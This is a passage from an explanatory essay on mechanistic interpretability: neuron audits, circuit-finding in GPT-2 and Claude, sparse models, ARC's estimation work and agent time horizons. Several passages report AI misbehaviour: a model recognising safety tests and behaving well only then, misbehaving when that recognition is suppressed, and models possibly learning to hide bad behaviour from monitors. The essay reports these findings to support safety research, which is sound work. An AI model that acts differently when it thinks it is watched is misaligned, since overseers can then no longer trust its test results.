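To estimate how common clean neurons are, Cammarata counted "poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In newer models like this one, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

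$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u$$

Both $g$ and $u$ are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. The SiLU function leaves a large positive $g$ almost unchanged and shrinks a large negative one to nearly zero, so $g$ works as a gate. Since $u$ can be positive or negative, the activation can too, and a neuron may respond to one thing with a positive value and to another with a negative one. Each of these two signs is called a neuron pole. In a preliminary audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

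Hindustan Times reports that he also studied GPT-2 XL again with modern AI tools. In a random sample of 500 neurons, about 70% had just one main meaning, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

### The reception

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. *The Beauty of Something Grown* connects the essay to the argument from steam engines, but allows that Cammarata may be wrong about his breakthrough or what it means. It also quotes Olah's remark that much of a neural network might turn out to be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

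Specialists were less enthusiastic about the essay. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff outside the field were treating it as the second coming of Christ, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who had led the work on OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, were calling it fine. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responded with a critical parable. thezvi took his reaction to mean that he had become slightly less pessimistic.

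Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thought Cammarata defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic. The "do it yourself" neuron is a good test of this complaint. Its meanings share a history, but anyone who relied on the label "iy" would be surprised when it fired.

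### Why 1.7% and 90% measure different things

Many readers took the essay to mean that the share of neurons people can interpret had risen from 1.7% to 90%. thezvi warns that the two figures aren't comparable. They differ in almost every respect:

| Model | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-4's description predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% of neurons |
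| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes a model look easier to understand. If 100 neurons each have one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative, none of the neurons has a single meaning, but all 200 poles do. GPT-2 XL's neurons hardly ever take negative values far from zero, so counting poles instead of neurons makes little difference for that model.

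The larger change is in the criterion. The 2023 project tested whether a description could predict how strongly a neuron fires, including when it fires weakly. The 2026 figures depend on a judgement about what the neuron mainly does, which is based mostly on strong activations. Suppose that, in a text of 1,000 words, a neuron fires at strength 10 on five words about the *Titanic*, at strength 2 on 200 assorted words, and not at all on the rest. The description "the *Titanic*" fits every strong activation, so the neuron has one main function. But someone who predicts 10 for those five words and 0 elsewhere will get a correlation of only about 0.65 with the real activations, so the neuron will fail the 2023 test.

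Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on choices such as how weak an activation to include. In the sets he examined most closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, though the samples were small. He included a percentage mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

Other reasonable tests give different answers. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), an AI model describes a neuron, then uses only that description to predict which of 20 new passages the neuron fires on. The neuron fires on ten of them, so guessing would get half right. For a language model designed to let only a few neurons fire at a time, the predictions were 86.6% accurate. That was 43% higher than for a comparable ordinary model, which implies that the ordinary model's neurons scored about 61%, not much better than guessing. The model describing the neurons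 was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a better one might have scored higher on the same neurons.

A neuron can also look quite different when judged by its effect on the model instead of by what activates it. When a neuron in a language model fires, it adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its activation, to the information passing through the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Nearly all neurons are clean by this standard, though the "John" neuron would still be a poor detector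 of religious text.

Researchers have also compared neurons directly with the autoencoder features that many of them now study instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than ones built from these features. Jacob Steinhardt, who had earlier compared neural networks to ecosystems, is a co-author. But in a small trial on images, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found autoencoder features substantially easier to interpret. For each of 100 random neurons, an AI model rated how clearly four generated pictures showed a shared concept. The neurons averaged 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 4. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* likewise found neurons a poor guide to AlexNet, an image network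 from 2012. That result is less of a problem for Cammarata, who blames much of the mess in old networks on their design.

### Testing the descriptions

The essay presented a working hypothesis, and Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The researchers studied a newer Qwen model that divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few experts. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers then tested in three ways.

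Given a description of a neuron, another AI model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. The model could also guess the neuron's activations. When the researchers switched a neuron off and used these guesses in its place, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired, at least where the neuron fired strongly. Using the descriptions, an AI model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues concluded that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, but acknowledged that some are genuinely polysemantic.

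These tests are much better than the essay's, because the descriptions could have failed them. But 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds if someone wants to use a description as an alarm. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the AI model correctly judges 95% of the passages where the neuron fires strongly and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the model would catch 95 of the 100 real cases and raise 4,995 false alarms.

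Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. That supports the decision to concentrate on strong activations, at least for ordinary text. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct next token. If the average was 2, it rose by 0.058. The same rise in the average could be spread evenly across tokens, in which case it hardly matters, or it could come from one token in every 100 on which the loss rose by 5.8, which would divide the probability of the correct token there by about 330 ($e^{5.8} \approx 330$).

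testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related concern about the text that researchers use. People took up this research largely to find harmful behaviour that nobody expected, and descriptions that work on ordinary text may not cover it. Pomerleau's driving network would have passed any test that used only roads with grass beside them.

### Neurons in combination

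Nanda's more serious worry is that knowing some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In a silly example he gave, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. But combinations of neurons can have meanings of their own. In the network with two neurons, neuron 1 means a cat when it fires alone and a boat when neuron 2 fires as well, so labelling each neuron separately would never reveal the boats. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question. He expects the work to get easier because, as in a crossword, each answer limits what the neighbouring ones can be.

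Some evidence supports his view. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to alter many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron holds the fact. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and a person could still make sense of the group.

In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also fallen short in this kind of comparison in 2025, but neurons, unlike sparse autoencoders, need no extra training.

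The number of neurons involved is itself a problem. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than the 2.9% in Goodfire's paper. Among the models that don't use a mixture of experts, larger ones needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

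According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center believes that people can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. This is compatible with the 90% figure, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they produce an answer together. Describing the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token, in ten words each, would take nearly three million words, about five times the length of *War and Peace*. A computer could search the descriptions for a suspicious entry, but it would find one only if a neuron looked suspicious by itself.

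## Can an AI model's behaviour be explained from its parts?

Researchers look for circuits to work out how a model gets from a question to an answer. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable step of the computation.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

Besides neurons, a modern language model contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier words in a text to later ones. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and four colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 144 of these heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".

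To find the heads involved, the researchers ran the model on a sentence and on a variant with different names. Then they copied one head's activation from the second run into the first. If this changed the answer, the head mattered. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly and worked backwards to the ones that feed them.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some of these detect that "John" appears twice. Others pass this information to a last group, which copies the name that isn't repeated, "Mary", to the end of the sentence.

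Next they removed the other heads to see whether the circuit could do the job without them. Setting a head's output to zero might disrupt later parts of the model that normally receive some other value, so they replaced it with its average over many similar sentences. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right name:

$$F = \ln\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

The whole model averaged 3.56 and the circuit 3.10, or 87% as much. This means the model typically favoured the right name by about 35 to 1, and the circuit by about 22 to 1.

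That is a good result, but the test was lenient. It left all the model's neurons in place, and the circuit doesn't explain what they contribute. The result also depends on which average replaces a removed head's activation. Suppose a head has an activation of 8 on every sentence about someone giving something to someone, and close to 0 on other text. Its average over the test sentences is also 8, so replacing its activation with that average changes nothing, and the test can't show that the circuit depends on it.

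When Wang and colleagues removed the main heads that copy the name, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5%, because backup heads that had done little before took over the copying. So a part can be important even if removing it has almost no effect.

In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a model more than 500 times as large. They studied how it chooses the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice question once it has identified the right answer. The methods still picked out a small set of parts that mattered, but explaining those parts was harder. Some heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "the third item". But that explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

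### Tracing one answer in Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that works on large commercial models. It starts by replacing the model's neurons with features, about 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which copies the activations in a layer, the replacement uses the input to a layer's neurons to predict what they will add to that layer and later ones.

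The researchers then run the model on a single prompt. They hold the attention heads' choices of where to look fixed, and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the real one. With those things fixed, the input to any feature $j$ is a plain sum:

$$\text{input}_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + \text{corrections}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to $j$. Each term is one feature's contribution to another, so the researchers can draw a graph of the contributions, delete the small ones and group features with similar meanings.

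One of their examples was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", which it could have done by memorising that the two cities go together. The graph showed that it mostly works in two steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker path also runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

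The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check it on Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, because changing the state features would not have produced California's capital if Claude had only memorised the pair of cities.

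Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. A person needed a few hours to study even a short prompt, and the graphs don't explain why the attention heads attend where they do. When the researchers ran a replacement model without corrections, it predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. The corrections therefore represent a lot of unexplained computation, which may be important.

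Each graph also covers only one prompt. Later that year, a mathematician commenting on an essay about interpretability asked whether every small set of inputs might have its own mechanistic explanation, with no explanation that holds for all of them. Nobody has ruled this out. If it is true of large models, researchers could explain any mistake after it happened but couldn't say much about future ones.

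### Models that are built to be read

Researchers can also train a model so that its circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which brings the model closer to the near-decomposability that Herbert Simon described.

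One circuit handles quotation marks. In the programming language Python, a piece of text can start with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. Two neurons near the start of the model process the opening mark. One detects that it is a quotation mark, and the other detects which kind. Much later in the model, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies whether it is single or double to the end of the text, and the model then produces the matching mark. The circuit still worked when Gao and colleagues deleted the rest of the model.

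Another circuit determines how many square brackets are needed to close a list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among a hundred give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should therefore make the model choose the wrong number of brackets, and their test confirmed this. Someone who had tested the model only on short lists would have had no reason to suspect the problem.

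For a given level of performance on code, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares them with the circuit for Mary and John, which contains more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,600 channels. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao and colleagues also used a stricter test. They replaced each deleted part with its average over all the training text, so the test could no longer miss a part that is always active on one kind of sentence.

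The comparison favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues had to explain a model that others had trained for another purpose. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody will build a leading commercial model this way. Gao hopes to connect a sparse model to part of an existing one and use it as a guide to that part. Gao also admits that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

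### Should researchers aim for full understanding?

Gao's essay appeared during a debate in December 2025 over what interpretability research is for. Gao wants to understand neural networks fully, and compares the alternative to fixing software by changing settings until it seems to work. A programmer who does that doesn't know when the fault will come back. Future models will also be very different from current ones, and Gao expects an explanation of why a safety method works to outlast a method that only passes today's tests.

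Gao concedes that the field is nowhere near this goal. One strict test replaces a model's activations with values calculated from people's explanations of its features, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another test, causal scrubbing, checks whether an explanation is right about what doesn't matter. If the explanation is that an attention head responds only to which name is repeated, researchers should be able to swap in that head's activation from any other sentence with the same repeated name, and do the same throughout the model, without harming its performance. Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise.

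Gao thinks this gives the field room to measure its progress, since a test that everyone passes would be useless. That's fair, but researchers have to use weaker tests in the meantime, and those can make a poor explanation look good. He admits that researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because their results would look no more impressive than earlier work.

A commenter under the essay doubted that the goal made sense. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, nobody can achieve it, because models absorb more detail from the world than anyone can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant parts for each question, as Gao might suggest, would not be enough to make the person certain of an answer. They would also have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which would require knowing all the detail.

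Gao might then settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but thought that self-repair and heads that push against the right answer made it hard in practice. The Mary and John circuit has both. An investigator who switched off the main heads that copy names would expect the behaviour to stop, but it would continue almost unchanged.

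A team using a computer could overcome the limits of one person's memory, as the seL4 team did, but it would still have to rule out hidden exceptions.

The commenter still wanted people to pursue much of this research, partly because it may be more likely to apply to future models. Another commenter's reason was that if developers use a simple internal signal to catch bad behaviour, training may teach a model to hide it. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause.

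### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up on complete explanations as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointing results as one reason. Sparse autoencoders still made substantial errors when reproducing a model's activations, and the errors showed no sign of going away. Self-repair in models made experiments harder to interpret. Models had also begun to reason at length and use other software, so explaining how they produced each next word covered less and less of their behaviour.

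The team also thought other work would be more useful. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose standard tests for misaligned behaviour found none in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, took the difference as a rough pattern for "this is a test", and subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

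They did this with very little idea of how the model recognises a test or what it does next, much as a person can control a bicycle without knowing how it stays upright. However, subtracting a pattern can have side effects, and the team acknowledges that it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test.

A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda now recommends that researchers pick a concrete task related to safety, try the simplest method first, and judge their work by whether it helps. For example, one group of researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and another can try to discover it. The team doesn't rule out complete explanations with more time and investment. Lack of time is a practical barrier, but it may be decisive. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably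 dead", because the obstacles are too great to overcome before companies deploy AI as capable as people.

### Explaining a model with ten parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small models for anyone who still wanted to explain a network completely. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each does a simple task. The ones ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers, one at a time, and report the position of the second largest.

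ARC unusually defines an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, which means using the model's weights to deduce how often it is right, instead of running it on examples. If there are ten positions to choose from, a person who hasn't looked at the weights might estimate 10%, which counts as a mechanistic estimate but a very poor one. A good one should be at least as accurate as an estimate from running the model on random examples with the same amount of computing.

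The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and ten parameters, and reads just two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The second largest of two numbers is the smaller one. A version that ARC built by hand shows the idea. After the first number, the neurons hold $\max(0, x_0)$ and $\max(0, -x_0)$, so subtracting the second from the first gives back $x_0$. After the second number, they hold

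$$\max(0,\ x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\ x_0 - x_1)$$

If the first neuron is active, $x_1$ was larger, so the answer is the first position. If the second neuron is active, the answer is the second position.

The trained model does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off. When the two numbers are close, it compares $a_0x_0$ with $a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore goes wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. On a graph with $x_0$ along one axis and $x_1$ along the other, the mistakes fill two thin wedges beside the diagonal, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. ARC draws the inputs from a bell curve, which makes every direction on the graph equally likely, so the share of mistakes is

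$$\frac{2 \times 1/4096}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured error rate. It took a handful of calculations, while measuring the rate by trial would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

ARC also checks whether an explanation relies on too many coincidences. Each fact that had a one in two chance of being true counts as one bit of surprise. The explanation uses 14 facts about the signs and sizes of weights and four comparisons, at one bit each, plus two near-equalities that each had about a one in 2,048 chance, or 11 bits. The total is $14 + 4 + 22 = 40$ bits. If finding a model this good through training requires about 40 bits of selection, that accounts for all the surprise. ARC thinks the numbers plausibly match, and considers this model fully understood.

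### Where the explanations stop

The method requires checking every region of the graph separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the next model, ARC found approximate symmetries that let it check fewer regions, but the third model was too large for this approach.

| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
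| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly understood |

The researchers did make some progress on the model with 432 parameters. Two of its neurons, which they number 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, with a new number $x$, they update roughly as follows:

$$n_2 \leftarrow \max(0,\ n_2 + n_4)$$

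$$n_4 \leftarrow \max(0,\ x - n_2 - n_4)$$

Both updates use the old values. If the list begins 3, 7, 5, the neurons go from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 4), then (7, 0). Their sum is always the largest number so far.

Three more neurons use this pair to compute what the largest number would be without a particular recent number. This helps find the second largest, because the result changes only when the number left out is the largest, and it then equals the second largest. ARC built a 22-neuron model by hand that does this for all ten positions, and it was right 99% of the time.

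But the trained model has only 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 are densely connected to one another. ARC couldn't match them to the neurons in its own design. Each description is also only approximately true, and ARC couldn't keep track of the errors that build up as a result. So it had a good idea of what five neurons do, but couldn't deduce from this that the model would be right 95.3% of the time.

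Running the model is hard to beat because the model is so small. One list takes about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand lists take 29 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. That is enough to measure the model's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate did as well with the same amount of computing.

At least two readers tried to explain the model's behaviour from its parts. One found that four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another removed neurons one at a time and found that almost every removal made the model much less accurate. He then worked out which neurons are active for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, which reduces the model to ordinary multiplication and addition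 for each pair. This seemed close to what ARC wanted, but he had found some of the patterns by running the model, and a mechanistic estimate requires deducing them from the weights.

### What small failures say about large models

ARC explained the neurons that it could study almost alone but got stuck on the ones that all affect one another. Even in a model this small, the problem was a lack of near-decomposability rather than the length of the description, since the model's 432 weights fit on a page and its task fits in a sentence. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that experts have no hope of explaining a model with a trillion weights.

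Tiny models could be a poor guide to large ones because they have so few neurons. ARC's clean design needs 22 neurons, but training had to fit a solution into 16. A network with more neurons might have learned a tidier solution, much as OpenAI's sparse models have smaller circuits. However, no one has shown that large models are tidier in this way, and their self-repair suggests that redundant parts can make a model harder to study.

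ARC's standard is also far stricter than the usual one. Most people would say that biologists understand a feed-forward loop if they can explain why it ignores short signals, even without predicting how often a cell will respond correctly. By the usual standard, ARC had a reasonable partial explanation of its third model. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against research like the Dallas example, which aims to find one important step in a computation.

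The evidence is much worse for complete explanations. Large language models can easily pick out the second largest of ten numbers, so a full explanation of one would have to include how it does this, among everything else it can do. A large model may use a different and simpler method than ARC's tiny models, but it would be strange if the whole model were easy to explain when such a small task is hard to explain. ARC calls full understanding of its tiny models practically a prerequisite for full understanding of large ones. This is still no evidence of a fundamental barrier, because nobody has proved that the estimate is impossible and few people have tried to find it.

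### Predicting a network without running it

ARC made more progress in 2026 on networks that haven't been trained at all. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a network whose weights are random. Each neuron in such a network adds up many small, unrelated contributions, so its input roughly follows a bell curve. If the curve is centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is

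$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

The method carries such averages and spreads from layer to layer, along with the most important departures from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes as accurate as running the network on random inputs, with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

ARC's method was even better at estimating the chance of rare events, which matter most for safety. An event with a one-in-100-million chance will probably not occur in a million runs of a network. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC could sometimes estimate such a chance to within 30%. Downer's aircraft engineers lacked this kind of method.

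The method fails on trained models because training creates specific relationships between neurons that make the model useful but that a bell curve doesn't capture. ARC hopes to give the method "advice" about which relationships to track, and to update that advice after each training step. It expects this to be much harder than its work so far.

Depth is also a problem. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve on the method. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. *Predicting a network without running*, an account of that phase by the entrant jamesrahenry, reports that the best approach was still to run the network on random inputs and average the results. The second phase, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, used wider networks with half as many layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge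 is live*. Those networks should suit ARC's method better.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned in 2026 as its executive director, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Axios reported in September that Christiano was also joining OpenAI's board (*OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he divides ARC's plan into two bets that closely match the distinction between fundamental and practical barriers.

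The first bet is that every regularity in a computation's behaviour has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have often found surprising patterns, such as billiard balls that gather on one side of a table, and someone has eventually explained nearly all of them. He sees neural networks as more complicated than those systems but not different in kind.

The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the thing to be explained. People discovered and explained most mathematical patterns by hand. Training finds a neural network's behaviour automatically, so perhaps an automatic procedure could find the explanation too. Christiano gives this less than an even chance. The proofs that small circuits are hard to find don't settle the question, because ARC is looking for good estimates instead.

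Even if both bets succeed, the resulting explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges. A computer would use the explanation to predict, for example, whether a model tells the truth only during training. Christiano estimates a roughly 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

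## How studying AI differs from studying machines and organisms

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares mechanistic interpretability to the study of steam engines. In October 2026 he wrote that people long knew that the engines worked but not why, and that investigating why led to thermodynamics. By contrast, *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls people's ignorance of how their own AI models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Ball seems closer to the truth, since passengers boarded steamboats while engineers were still arguing about why boilers exploded. But the precedent supports optimism only if AI researchers work under conditions at least as good as those that engineers and biologists had.

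### Exact readings and cheap experiments

Ball compares the intricacy of a large language model to biochemistry, but points out that researchers have perfect information about what goes on inside the model. In most natural sciences, getting the information is a major obstacle. With about $100 million from the US government, the MICrONS consortium took most of a decade to map the wiring in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, roughly a five-hundredth of the whole. It recorded the neurons' activity before cutting the tissue into thousands of slices, so nobody could test ideas from the map on the same mouse. Anyone can download every weight of Qwen3-32B, the model whose neurons Cammarata audited, in about 65 gigabytes of files.

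*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that experiments on a network are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene at any point in it, as precisely as they like. It compares them to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will. In practice, reproducing a result exactly requires researchers to fix the model's random choices and keep the arithmetic in the same order, but this is much easier than getting two worms to behave alike.

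AI models are also easier to study because they can be copied exactly. Randi and colleagues had to combine results from 113 worms, each slightly different. Someone studying a network can run it twice on the same sentence, change one activation the second time, and know that any difference in the answer comes from that change. Weights also don't age the way the skin of the Aloha 737 did, so a copy of an AI model has exactly the weights its developers tested, though it may receive very different inputs.

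These advantages don't remove the problem of combinations. Testing every group of four among the 188 neurons in a worm's head would take about 48 years. If a computer could run 10,000 such tests a second on a network of the same size, it would finish in under an hour and a half. But the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token, which makes

$$\binom{286{,}000}{2} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{10} \text{ pairs} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{286{,}000}{3} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{15} \text{ groups of three}$$

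Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips, and each can run a short prompt 400 times a second. For a single prompt, testing every pair would take about 28 hours, and testing every group of three would take about 300 years. For groups of three or more, the researchers are in much the same position as the biologists, and can finish only if most combinations don't matter.

Complete data doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Jonas and Kording had complete data on their microprocessor and still couldn't work out how it operated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that understanding of neural networks "remains elusive" for a related reason. Researchers can read a network's numbers, but they have to infer the things they want to know about, such as features, as physicists inferred subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the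 algorithms networks use to handle new cases, and they think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. Better access doesn't show that such explanations exist, though it will help researchers find them sooner if they do.

Outside researchers can read every weight of Qwen or Gemma, but the developers of the leading commercial models keep their weights secret.

### Borrowing the methods of biology

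In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI models as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour into smaller functions, finding the parts that carry out each one, and putting the parts back together to check the explanation.

The main example Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues give is the group of neurons that detects curves in InceptionV1. The group spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. To test whether these neurons detected curves in general or only particular curved objects, the researchers made artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons responded to those as well. They also traced the connections backwards and found that simple edge detectors feed into detectors for lines and slight curves, which in turn feed into the curve detectors.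 One of them then used this explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network responded to images in much the same way as the original.

That last step is a demanding test. A biologist who claims to understand a fly's wing can't build another from parts and compare the two. But curves are an easy case, because people already had a word for them and the neurons sit near the start of the network, where the processing is simplest.

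Kästner and Crook also describe a case more relevant to safety. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned to match pictures with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP would classify the apple as a phone. No one had expected this from ordinary reliability tests. When researchers looked inside the model, they found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and allowed them to predict similar ones. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine the same weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

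Kästner and Crook consider the objection that biology is a discouraging model, because after decades of work nobody has a complete explanation of the brain. They reply that AI researchers know how their networks were made and what is in them, and can do any experiment they like. Developers can also choose to build models that are easier to study, which nobody can do with a mouse. OpenAI's sparse models are an example, though a very expensive one. Kästner and Crook conclude that "cautious optimism" is reasonable. They think networks can be divided into parts to a greater or lesser degree, and that only research can settle how far.

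ARC's difficulties with a 432-parameter model suggest that the methods will work well on some parts of a network and badly on others, as they have in biology.

### AI agents as researchers

Unlike steam engines, AI systems can help researchers study how they work. Ball thinks AI agents could do much of the work of interpreting neurons, and at Goodfire agents have already done so, writing the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. Interpretability suits agents well in one respect, because a computer can check many of the steps.

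METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, measures how long a task agents can manage. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. One can write the curve as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the agent succeeds half the time, and $h$ is called its time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour.

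OpenAI's researchers found agents less capable in their own daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That horizon doubles about every five months and is less than a tenth of METR's.

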